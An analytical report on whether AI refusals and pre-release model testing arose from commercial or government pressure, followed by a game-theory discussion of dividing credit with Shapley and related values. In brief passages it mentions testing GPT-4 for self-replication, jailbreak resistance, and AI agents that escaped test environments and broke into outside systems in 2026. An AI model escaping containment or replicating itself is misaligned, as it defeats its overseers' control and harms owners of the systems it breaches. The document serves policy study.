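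Neither model can show whether commercial pressure was enough, because both assume that unsafe products cost somebody money. If the extra revenue from safety is zero in Laufer and colleagues' model, or b is zero in Tsoy's, neither side invests anything. The models describe how demand for safety passes from customers to developers, but whether customers demand refusals about nerve agents is a separate empirical question. Both also treat safety as something that earns or saves a firm money, whereas a refusal can lose a sale.

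### A verdict for each kind of refusal

These grades are judgements about a world with ordinary law and commercial pressure but no safety researchers or AI regulators, by the end of 2024:

| Kind of refusal | Would it have come anyway? | Main reason | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, sexual material and self-harm, in mainstream chatbots | Very likely, though often as a filter | Zo, Facebook's 2020 work and early business filters | Several mainstream vendors keeping large business customers for years without such protections |
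| Ordinary crime, such as bomb recipes or hacking | Likely for plain requests, doubtful against jailbreaks | Journalists can test plain requests easily, but Mistral launched without refusals | Contracts from before 2023 in which customers demanded resistance to jailbreaks |
| Sexualised pictures of real people | Likely at cautious firms, unlikely everywhere | xAI restricted them only after governments acted | Internal messages showing that xAI chose its January limits before any government contacted it |
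| Biological and chemical weapons | Plausible for crude requests, unlikely in a robust form | The harm is rare and hard to trace, and the best protections cost money | A vendor with no safety advisers or outside commitments paying for strong protections on its own |

The second row could change soonest. The case for commercial pressure would be much stronger if records at the Chinese company Z.ai showed that business customers had asked for GLM-5.2 to refuse hacking requests, and that the company had not simply copied Western models.

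## Would companies have tested models before release without government pressure?

Companies face commercial pressure over a model's less visible dangers only if somebody tests for them. The leading developers now run such tests before release, and since 2023 two American presidents and the British government have asked them to. These requests do not by themselves show that the companies test because governments asked.

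Testing before release covers different practices, and a company can do one without the others:

- **In-house red-teaming.** The company's own staff try to make the model misbehave.
- **Private outside testing.** The company gives the unreleased model to independent experts or to a non-profit that specialises in such tests.
- **Government testing.** The company gives the unreleased model to a public body, such as Britain's AI Security Institute.

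### The tests of GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the testing in between. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 and engaged more than 50, in fields including chemistry, nuclear risk, law and disinformation. They worked with early versions that had few safeguards. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and concluded that it probably could not yet. OpenAI also measured how often versions of the model produced hate speech or advice on self-harm and crime.

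The White House obtained its first promises about testing in July 2023, eleven months after OpenAI started recruiting outside testers for GPT-4, so those promises can't have caused the model's in-house red-teaming or its private outside testing. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) dates the company's use of outside red-teamers to the 2022 launch of DALL-E 2, an image generator that preceded GPT-4.

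No government is known to have asked for tests like these before GPT-4's release. OpenAI may have been anticipating the EU's AI Act, but the European Parliament voted for requirements on chatbot models only after the release.

The GPT-4 tests are good evidence that OpenAI didn't need government pressure to test the model before release. They are weaker evidence about other companies, because OpenAI had close ties to safety researchers, including Christiano, who had worked there. OpenAI also acknowledged that the way it found testers probably favoured risks that already worried academics and AI firms. A developer outside that circle might not have thought to test for self-replication.

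### The promises to the White House

Seven companies made the July 2023 promises: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces much of the text. The companies promised to red-team major new models, both in-house and externally, for risks involving biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, control of physical systems, self-replication and social harms such as bias. They also promised to work towards sharing information about dangerous abilities with governments and with each other. The promises did not oblige them to let a government test a model.

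The July promises covered only models more powerful than those already released, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, so a company could release an untested model as capable as GPT-4 without breaking its promise. For companies that joined in September, the promises covered only models more powerful than the company's own most advanced one. The White House did not set up a way to check whether companies complied.

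The White House's list of risks closely resembles what OpenAI and its testers had examined in GPT-4, including self-replication. The White House was probably asking the rest of the industry to match what the leading developers were already doing.

### A duty to report and an invitation to test

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that made part of this compulsory. Anyone developing a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to report the model and the results of red-team tests to the government. But a company could comply without giving officials any access to the model.

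The wording of Biden's order suggests that ideas were moving from industry to government. The order described AI red-teaming as a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities". Seven months earlier, OpenAI's account of GPT-4 had used a definition, taken from an earlier publication, that began "a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities". The order also told the standards agency NIST to write red-teaming guidelines. According to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, these would draw partly on methods that companies like OpenAI had developed, though OpenAI benefits from describing itself as the model for government policy.

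Government testing began with voluntary agreements. Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, when nine companies agreed to let governments test their models. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither country had a law that required a company to hand over a model.

### What the companies could show by the end of 2024

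Wang and colleagues checked whether the 16 companies had kept their promises to the White House. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by 31 December 2024. Two of the researchers scored each indicator independently and agreed 76 per cent of the time, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 and Apple lowest at 13.

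On testing, their scores break down as follows:

| Evidence that the company had published | First seven signatories | Eight who joined in September 2023 | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house red-teaming | 6 | 1 | No |
| External red-teaming | 4 | 4 | No |
| Sharing non-public information with government | 2 | 0 | No |

If signing had led companies to start in-house red-teaming, there should be more evidence of it from the September group, which had 15 months to begin. Only Nvidia in that group had published any. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group scored higher overall because its existing practices already fitted the promises. In that case, companies signed because they were willing to test, and signing may have changed little.

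But several of the later signatories mainly sell products built on other companies' models, so they may have had less to test. A zero also means only that a company published no adequate evidence. It may still have tested in private. The two companies that shared information with the government, OpenAI and Anthropic, qualified through their 2024 agreements with the American institute. The researchers don't say how they treated access for the British institute, so the true number may be higher than two.

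The study has no scores from before July 2023, so it can't show how much the promises changed companies' behavior. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did differently because of such promises. A company could have published a list of those changes six months after signing, with little effort.

### Taking the duty away

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. This allows a withdrawal test, as when a doctor stops a drug to see whether the symptoms return. If the order was keeping companies testing their models, they should have tested less afterwards.

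Government testing continued after Biden left office. In February 2025 the American institute agreed with Scale AI, which evaluates models, to develop tests that developers could take voluntarily (Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*). Officials may have negotiated the deal under Biden, but it stayed in place. In October 2026 the partnership released its first benchmark, 600 questions about chemistry that has both beneficial and harmful uses, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

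In May 2026 the centre, by then called CAISI, announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier agreements. It had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which a private tester can't easily offer.

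Companies also kept hiring outside testers, but gave them little time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a non-profit, tested the biology abilities of GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it in September 2026. OpenAI had agreed to give SecureBio five business days but gave it four. Several evaluators have adopted a standard that says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. The head of policy at another testing group told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

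Companies no longer had to report their test results to the government, and the government became less open about testing. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the Commerce Department removed details of the new agreements from its website in May 2026, and that in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. The centre's tests also appeared to have little influence on the administration's decision to restrict exports of two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. In their reports on recent models, OpenAI and Anthropic listed several weaknesses found by the British institute but none found by the American centre.

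That testing continued can mean that companies had their own reasons to test. It can also mean that the earlier pressure had a lasting effect. By January 2025 the companies had testing staff, contracts and officials they knew, and they may have expected a later president to restore the duty. A simple model shows how hard the two are to tell apart:

L(t) = B + (L₀ − B) × e^(−rt)

L₀ is the amount of testing when the pressure ends, B is the amount that companies would eventually settle on without it, and r is how fast its influence fades. Suppose that L₀ is 100, meaning that companies test every leading model. About 1.4 years passed between the revocation and Trump's own order on AI testing in June 2026. With invented values for the rest, the amount of testing by then would be:

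| Explanation | B | r (per year) | Testing after 1.4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies have their own reasons | 100 | Any | 100 |
| Pressure mattered and its influence fades fast | 20 | 2 | 25 |
| Pressure mattered and its influence fades slowly | 20 | 0.2 | 80 |

The continued testing is strong evidence against the second row. To distinguish the first row from the third, an analyst would need reliable data on how many models companies tested and how thoroughly. The government now publishes less of that information.

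Government pressure was also only partly withdrawn. Trump revoked the order but did not cancel the companies' promises, as Wang and colleagues note, and he kept the American centre. Britain kept asking companies for access to their models, and most of the leading developers had also made promises at the Seoul summit. The revocation therefore mainly shows what happens without the reporting duty. That duty was apparently not what kept companies testing, but nobody has seen what they would do if every government stopped asking.

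### Trump's order and the British institute

Trump signed his own order on 2 June 2026. He had called off an earlier signing because he didn't want to slow the industry down, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The order asks developers to voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release.

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the government selects the models using a classified benchmark of hacking ability. Security agencies build the benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross its threshold. Developers are then supposed to offer those models to the government before "trusted partners", such as firms that run critical infrastructure, receive them. The article criticises this arrangement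 because the same official sets the standard and judges the models against it.

The White House finished the detailed framework by its August deadline but has not published it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. As of September, neither the companies nor the government had to release the results or say who had taken part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that the company had submitted Astra. A company that declined could stay silent, so outsiders can't calculate how much the order increased testing. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had signed their agreements with the centre a month before the order, so the order can't have caused those agreements unless the companies were anticipating it.

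In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's institute until American officials had tested them. Mint, citing Politico, quotes an official who called this the policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 to approved customers on 1 September without giving it to the British institute. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing, although it had given similar American bodies access. OpenAI, however, let the institute test Astra before releasing it that month.

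The difference between the two models is informative, but it doesn't show that the White House request caused it. Anthropic's explanation was that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic may have decided to restrict access before the request was made, or officials may have conveyed the request privately before Anthropic decided. OpenAI could also have complied with an America-first policy by letting American officials finish before the British began. Either way, the institute's access to a model depended on decisions that Britain didn't control.

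The administration reversed its request in October. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, was "very confident" of access to the latest models but avoided promising that it would last. The reversal could have allowed a second withdrawal test, because one institute's access was interrupted and then restored. So far the evidence concerns only OpenAI. In December the AI Security Institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and OpenAI confirmed that the institute had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. But OpenAI had also given the institute the earlier Astra, so a new Anthropic model would be a better test of whether the reversal mattered.

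The December results also illustrate what government testing can add. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*, the institute expected its simulated company network to challenge models for months, but GPT-6.2 Astra broke through it in just over five hours for about $50. The institute had briefed the prime minister before publication, and Britain's cyber security agency urged organisations to reassess their defences. A private tester might have found the same ability, but would have found it harder to get a government to act so quickly.

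### The accord and the summer's incidents

On 29 September 2026, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with companies over regulating them. The Associated Press reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance, and that companies can limit outside evaluators' access or choose not to use them.

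Any new testing could be a response to the accord or to incidents over the summer, when AI agents under test at several companies escaped their test environments and broke into outside systems. Anthropic and OpenAI announced more work with outside evaluators after those incidents and before the accord, so the accord didn't cause those announcements unless the companies knew it was coming. These two companies were also the most closely associated with the incidents, so the incidents explain their expansion better than the accord does, though both already used outside testers more than most companies. The accord could still make a difference at Meta or Nvidia.

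However, the incidents happened during the companies' own tests, so they can't be the reason the companies began testing. Trump also signed his June order before the public learned about the incidents. The framework came out of that order and met a deadline set in June, although the incidents may have influenced its contents while officials were still writing it.

The incidents also affected governments, so if testing increases after a government acts, the incidents may have caused both the increase and the government's action. Britain promised its institute an extra £120 million in October, and The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the plans to growing concern about AI and hacking.

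The incidents may also bring back compulsory reporting, this time of security failures instead of test results. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reports that on 9 October Trump's AI task force said developers must report security incidents. But in November the task force was still discussing standards for these reports, and IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* states that the administration had announced no mandatory requirements. The October statement was probably a plan or expectation, not yet an enforceable rule.

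### Where the tests disagree

For each practice, the table lists evidence from dates and from comparisons between companies or countries. The "Without government pressure" column gives a verdict on whether the practice would have emerged anyway, which is a judgement because nobody has observed a world in which governments took no interest.

| Practice | Without government pressure | Dates | Comparisons |
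|---|---|---|---|
| In-house red-teaming | Very likely at the leading developers | OpenAI did it before any known request | Common among the first White House signatories, rarely documented among later ones |
| Private outside testing | Likely at some developers, with limited access | OpenAI did it in 2022, and OpenAI and Anthropic expanded it before the 2026 accord | Documented at about half of each group of signatories |
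| Government testing | None without a public body willing to test, but likely without a legal duty | Agreements followed government invitations | Britain obtained access without imposing a duty |

The results are most consistent for in-house red-teaming at OpenAI and less informative about companies that lagged behind. The White House promises may have led a late adopter to test sooner, but there is published evidence for only a few of the September signatories, which gives this little support.

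OpenAI's early use of private outside testers shows that government didn't create the practice, but the dates of the first tests can't show whether government pressure later made it spread or improved its quality. For example, a company that would have given evaluators four days anyway may give them 20 if a regulator insists. The EU's rules recommend outside evaluation, but no law yet requires it, so this effect remains largely untested.

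The dates and the withdrawal test give the most clearly conflicting results for government testing. Governments created the institutes and asked for access, so the dates suggest they deserve much of the credit. But testing continued after Biden's order ended, so by the withdrawal test they seem to deserve little. The evidence suggests an explanation that fits both results, which is that governments had to offer testing but didn't have to compel companies to accept it. Softer pressure may still have mattered, since companies that want federal contracts have reason to please officials. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) describes companies pitching ideas to keep getting those contracts.

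The analysis could change if more companies disclosed what they tested before July 2023. OpenAI's records are unusually detailed, but it is harder to reconstruct what Google, Meta and Amazon were doing. If their internal plans showed that they first arranged outside tests because the White House asked, governments would deserve much more credit for spreading the practice than the GPT-4 case suggests. If they had planned the tests before the White House approached them, the July promises would look mainly like a public description of work already under way.

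## How can credit be divided among actors who were all needed?

Suppose two people found a company together, and neither would have done it without the other. By the but-for test, each is responsible for the whole company, so their contributions add up to two companies. Government testing of unreleased models raises the same problem, because the government and the developer could each claim all the credit.

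This is not an error when one person is making a decision. If one founder is thinking of pulling out before the company starts, the whole company depends on that choice, even though it also depends on the other founder. It becomes an error when someone adds the two figures together, or uses them to divide something that exists only once, such as a prize. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham point out in *The Shapley Value*, their course on game theory, that if every member of a group is essential, nobody can pay each of them their full contribution.

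Dividing each figure by the number of people solves the founders' problem but not the opposite one, where no single person was needed. Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus, and either would have done it without the other. Sempere (2019) points out in *Shapley values* that their but-for contributions are both zero, so dividing them still gives neither any credit.

### Averaging over every order

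The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule in 1953 that handles both cases. Under this rule, each actor gets credit for the change they make, on average, when the actors join one at a time in a random order. The founder who joins first adds nothing and the one who joins second adds the whole company. Each joins second in half of the possible orders, so each gets half the credit. With Newton and Leibniz, whoever joins first adds calculus and the other adds nothing, so they also get half each. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described this as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random", where a coalition is any group of the actors, including an empty one.

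If v(S) is what coalition S would achieve by itself, the share of actor i is

φᵢ = (1/n) Σ [v(S with i) − v(S)] / C(n − 1, s)

Here n is the number of actors, and the sum runs over every coalition S that excludes actor i. S has s members, and C(n − 1, s) is the number of coalitions of that size that exclude i. The formula averages the difference i makes to coalitions of each size, then averages those results over all the sizes.

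The rule meets four conditions:

- **Efficiency.** The shares add up to what all the actors achieve together.
- **Symmetry.** Two actors who would make the same difference to every coalition get equal shares.
- **Null player.** An actor who makes no difference to any coalition gets nothing.
- **Additivity.** An actor's share of two achievements combined is the sum of its shares of each.

Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, proved a strong version of the result that only the Shapley value meets all four conditions. The but-for test, for example, fails the first. Anyone who disputes the Shapley shares therefore has to dispute one of the conditions or the use of the rule for this purpose. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, calls the Shapley value an "a priori evaluation of the prospects of a player", meaning an assessment made before anything has happened, so using it to assign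 credit afterwards is an extension.

### A company, a government and campaigners

Suppose a safeguard appears only if a company agrees to build it and either a government or a campaign presses the company to do so. Both pressed, and the company agreed. *Necessary players and values* (Gonçalves-Dosantos, García-Jurado and colleagues, 2024) describes a council with the same structure, in which three parties hold 24, 15 and 9 votes and a proposal needs 25. The largest party needs one of the other two to pass a proposal, and those two can't pass one without it.

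The but-for test gives the company 1 and the other two 0, because the government and the campaign could each have replaced the other. The Shapley value averages what an actor adds alone, when it joins one other actor, and when it joins both. The company adds 0 alone, 1 when it joins either of the others, and 1 when it joins both, so its share is (0 + 1 + 1)/3 = 2/3. The government adds 0 alone and 0 when it joins both. When it joins one actor, it adds 1 if that actor is the company and 0 if it is the campaign, which averages to ½. Its share is (0 + ½ + 0)/3 = 1/6, and the campaign's is the same.

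Now suppose the campaign was really two separate groups, each able to move the company by itself. With four actors, the company's share rises to 3/4 and each of the others gets 1/12. The government's share has halved, although it did the same thing as before. The two groups together still get 1/6, so the credit the government lost went to the company.

If the two groups could have moved the company only by acting together, the shares change again, to 1/4 for the government, 7/12 for the company and 1/12 for each group. Both versions fit the original story, in which "a campaign" would have been enough. An analyst therefore has to find out what each group could have done alone before counting them separately.

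Sempere found the same sensitivity in a hypothetical vaccination programme. An Indian state spends $60 million to vaccinate 30 per cent of its 10 million people, and a charity spends $100,000 on reminders that raise this to 35 per cent. The charity's cost per vaccination is $0.40 if the state counts as one actor and $2.20 if it counts as ten agencies that were all needed. The charity is more cost-effective than the state either way, but whether it is cheaper than another charity at $1 per vaccination depends on how the state is counted.

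### Other rules for the same case

The Banzhaf value gives every coalition equal weight, without first averaging within each coalition size. The company makes a difference to three of the four coalitions it could join and the government to one of four, so their values are 3/4 and 1/4. According to Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues, the Banzhaf value satisfies symmetry, additivity and the null player condition, but not efficiency. Here the three values add up to 5/4. An analyst can rescale them to 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, but this produces another set of shares with no obvious reason to prefer it.

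Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues also propose the Γ value, whose shares add up to 1. It gives the company 7/12 and the others 5/24 each. Only the Shapley value meets all four conditions. The Γ value breaks the null player condition, so it can give credit to an actor who made no difference to anything.

The Owen value, which Guillermo Owen proposed in 1977, divides credit among actors who belong to blocs. *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) describes two steps, in which the blocs first divide the credit as if each were a single actor, and the members of each bloc then divide its share. In *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value*, He, Shan and Zhou (2025) state that a bloc's total is its Shapley value in the game between blocs. If the two campaign groups form a bloc, the company again gets 2/3 and the government 1/6, and these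 shares would be the same however many groups the campaign contained.

But someone has to decide which actors to group into blocs. Putting the government and both groups into one bloc called "outside pressure" cuts the company's share to 1/2, so the company has a reason to count them separately.

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure something else, which is how close each actor was to being decisive. An actor's degree of responsibility is

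1 / (N + 1)

where N is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on that actor. The company was decisive already, so N = 0 and its responsibility is 1. The government would have been decisive if the campaign had stayed away, which is one change, so its responsibility is 1/2, and so is the campaign's. The measure also separates lopsided votes from close ones. In an 11–0 vote five others would have to switch before any one voter mattered, so each has a responsibility of 1/6, while in a 6–5 vote each winning voter has 1.

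The table compares the rules before and after the campaign splits into two groups that could each have moved the company alone:

| Rule | Company | Government | Campaign | Company, after split | Government, after split | Each group, after split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 3/4 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| Banzhaf | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 7/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
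| Owen, with the groups as a bloc | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Degrees of responsibility are not meant to add up to 1, so they can't divide a prize. But they may be closer to what people mean by credit. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research on how people explain events, reports experiments by Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado in which groups played a triangle-counting game. Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted how participants assigned responsibility within a group better than a simple but-for model.

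All the rules in the table rank the company first, which many people would find odd, since it may have fought the safeguard for a year before giving in. It scores highly because nothing could happen without its consent, and that doesn't show merit. Chockler and Halpern say their definitions deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives an actor had, both of which a moral judgement needs.

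The Shapley value can also reward an actor who did nothing. In one of Sempere's examples, the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity, spends $1 million on bed nets. If it had not, Britain's aid department would have spent $500,000 on them, and the department has no other use for the money. The Shapley value credits the charity with $750,000 and the department with $250,000, although the department was only a backup, like Billy, whose rock never reached the bottle. An analyst who first tests which actors were causes would give the department no share and treat its plan as a background condition. The charity's share is then its but-for contribution of $500,000, and the other $500,000 counts as spending that would have happened anyway.

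### The argument among effective altruists

Sempere wanted donors to use Shapley values to choose what to fund as well as to divide credit. In his main example, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each to donate. Project P costs $2,000 and does 15 units of good, while projects Q and R cost $1,000 each and do 10. If both donors give to P, each has a but-for impact of 15. If one funds Q and the other R, each has a but-for impact of only 10, but together they do 20 units of good instead of 15. Each donor's Shapley value is 7.5 in the first case and 10 in the second, so donors who maximised it would choose the better outcome. Sempere also claims, with an informal proof, that if everyone maximises their Shapley value per dollar, total cost-effectiveness is as high as it can be.

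The example is a weaker objection to the but-for test than it looks. The test favors P for Alice only if she expects Bob to fund P. If she expects him to fund R, giving to P achieves nothing and giving to Q achieves 10. The test gives her the right answer in both cases, and the problem is that she and Bob did not talk beforehand.

Critics used the same example against him. Suppose Bob has already paid his $1,000 to P and can't get it back. Alice can now add 15 units by completing P or 10 by funding Q. If Bob still counts as a fellow actor, her Shapley value is 7.5 for P and 10 for Q. Going by those values, she funds Q, which adds 5 fewer units than completing P would. Derek Parfit had made a similar argument in the 1980s against judging an act by one's share of the total good.

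In another example, a donor has $5,000 to give to one of two charities. The first would use it to save three lives, but another donor is 99.9 per cent certain to pay if this one doesn't, and extra money would achieve nothing. The second would save one life and has no other donor. A naive Shapley calculation credits the donor with half of the three lives at the first charity, or 1.5, and with 1 at the second. The donor should clearly choose by the but-for figures, which are 0.003 and 1.

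Some defenders replied that these calculations misuse the rule, because only people who are still deciding count as actors and a payment that is locked in is part of the background. That gives the right result for Alice, but it leaves her as the only actor, so her Shapley value is the same as her but-for contribution. Another reply was that large funders rarely face fixed behaviour. If a foundation always withdraws when somebody else might pay, the others notice and hold back too, so their decisions are still open even when they seem settled.

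*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* defends the rule on similar lines, calling it "indisputably correct" where actors cooperate, and warns that people who misjudge their own contribution will make poor decisions. The second reply is right about how funders behave. But a but-for estimate can and should include other funders' reactions, this year and later, so a careful one seems enough for choosing where the next dollar goes. Shares are useful for giving awards, judging track records and stopping several organisations from each claiming full credit for the same success.

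In the discussion, Sempere also accepted that some actors should be left out. For example, if a bus driver goes over a cliff and Superman carries the bus to its destination early, the Shapley value gives the driver half the credit. He thought perhaps only actors with similar aims should count. That would exclude many of the companies that adopted a safeguard under protest, which received the largest share of the credit in the invented case.

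### Every input is a counterfactual

The Shapley value is easy to calculate once the result for every possible coalition of actors is known. Three actors form 8 coalitions, four form 16 and ten form 1,024, but in each case the result is known only for the coalition in which everybody took part. Each of the others requires answering a but-for question, such as what the company would have done with the government but without the campaign, with the usual problem of choosing a baseline.

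Evidence sometimes shows what would happen without one of the actors. OpenAI's outside testing of GPT-4, for example, is evidence of what a company does without a government, but not of what it does without safety researchers.

In the invented case, let p be the chance of the safeguard with the company alone, q the chance with the company and the government, and r the chance with the company and the campaign. With all three it is certain, and without the company it is impossible. The shares are then

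company = 1/3 + p/3 + (q + r)/6

government = (q − p)/6 + (1 − r)/3

and the campaign's share is the government's with q and r swapped. The last term of the government's share contains its but-for contribution, 1 − r, which counts for twice as much as the difference it makes to the company alone. Changing the three guesses gives these shares, rounded:

| Company alone (p) | With government (q) | With campaign (r) | Company's share | Government's share | Campaign's share |
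|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 17% | 17% |
| 60% | 100% | 100% | 87% | 7% | 7% |
| 0 | 100% | 40% | 57% | 37% | 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The government's share runs from 7 to 37 per cent. Every row is consistent with what happened, because in each one all three acted and the safeguard appeared. People who disagree about commercial pressure disagree about the value of p.

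Because Shapley's rule is additive, an analyst who thinks the second and third rows equally likely can average either the probabilities or the shares and get 22 per cent for the government both ways. That figure is a fair summary of the analyst's uncertainty, but neither row gives that share, so the range should appear beside it. Mathematicians have extended Shapley's rule to cases where some coalitions' results are unknown, though whether an extension exists or gives a single answer depends on the kind of case.

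Chockler and Halpern account for an actor's uncertainty with a "degree of blame", which works for credit too. It is the degree of responsibility the actor should have expected before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and nobody knows which of their rifles holds the only live bullet. The marksman with the live bullet has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. A campaign that knows the company will give in to any pressure, and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the government will press too, should expect a responsibility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × ½ = 0.75. If the government then does press, the campaign's responsibility is 1/2, but that doesn't make its decision any worse.
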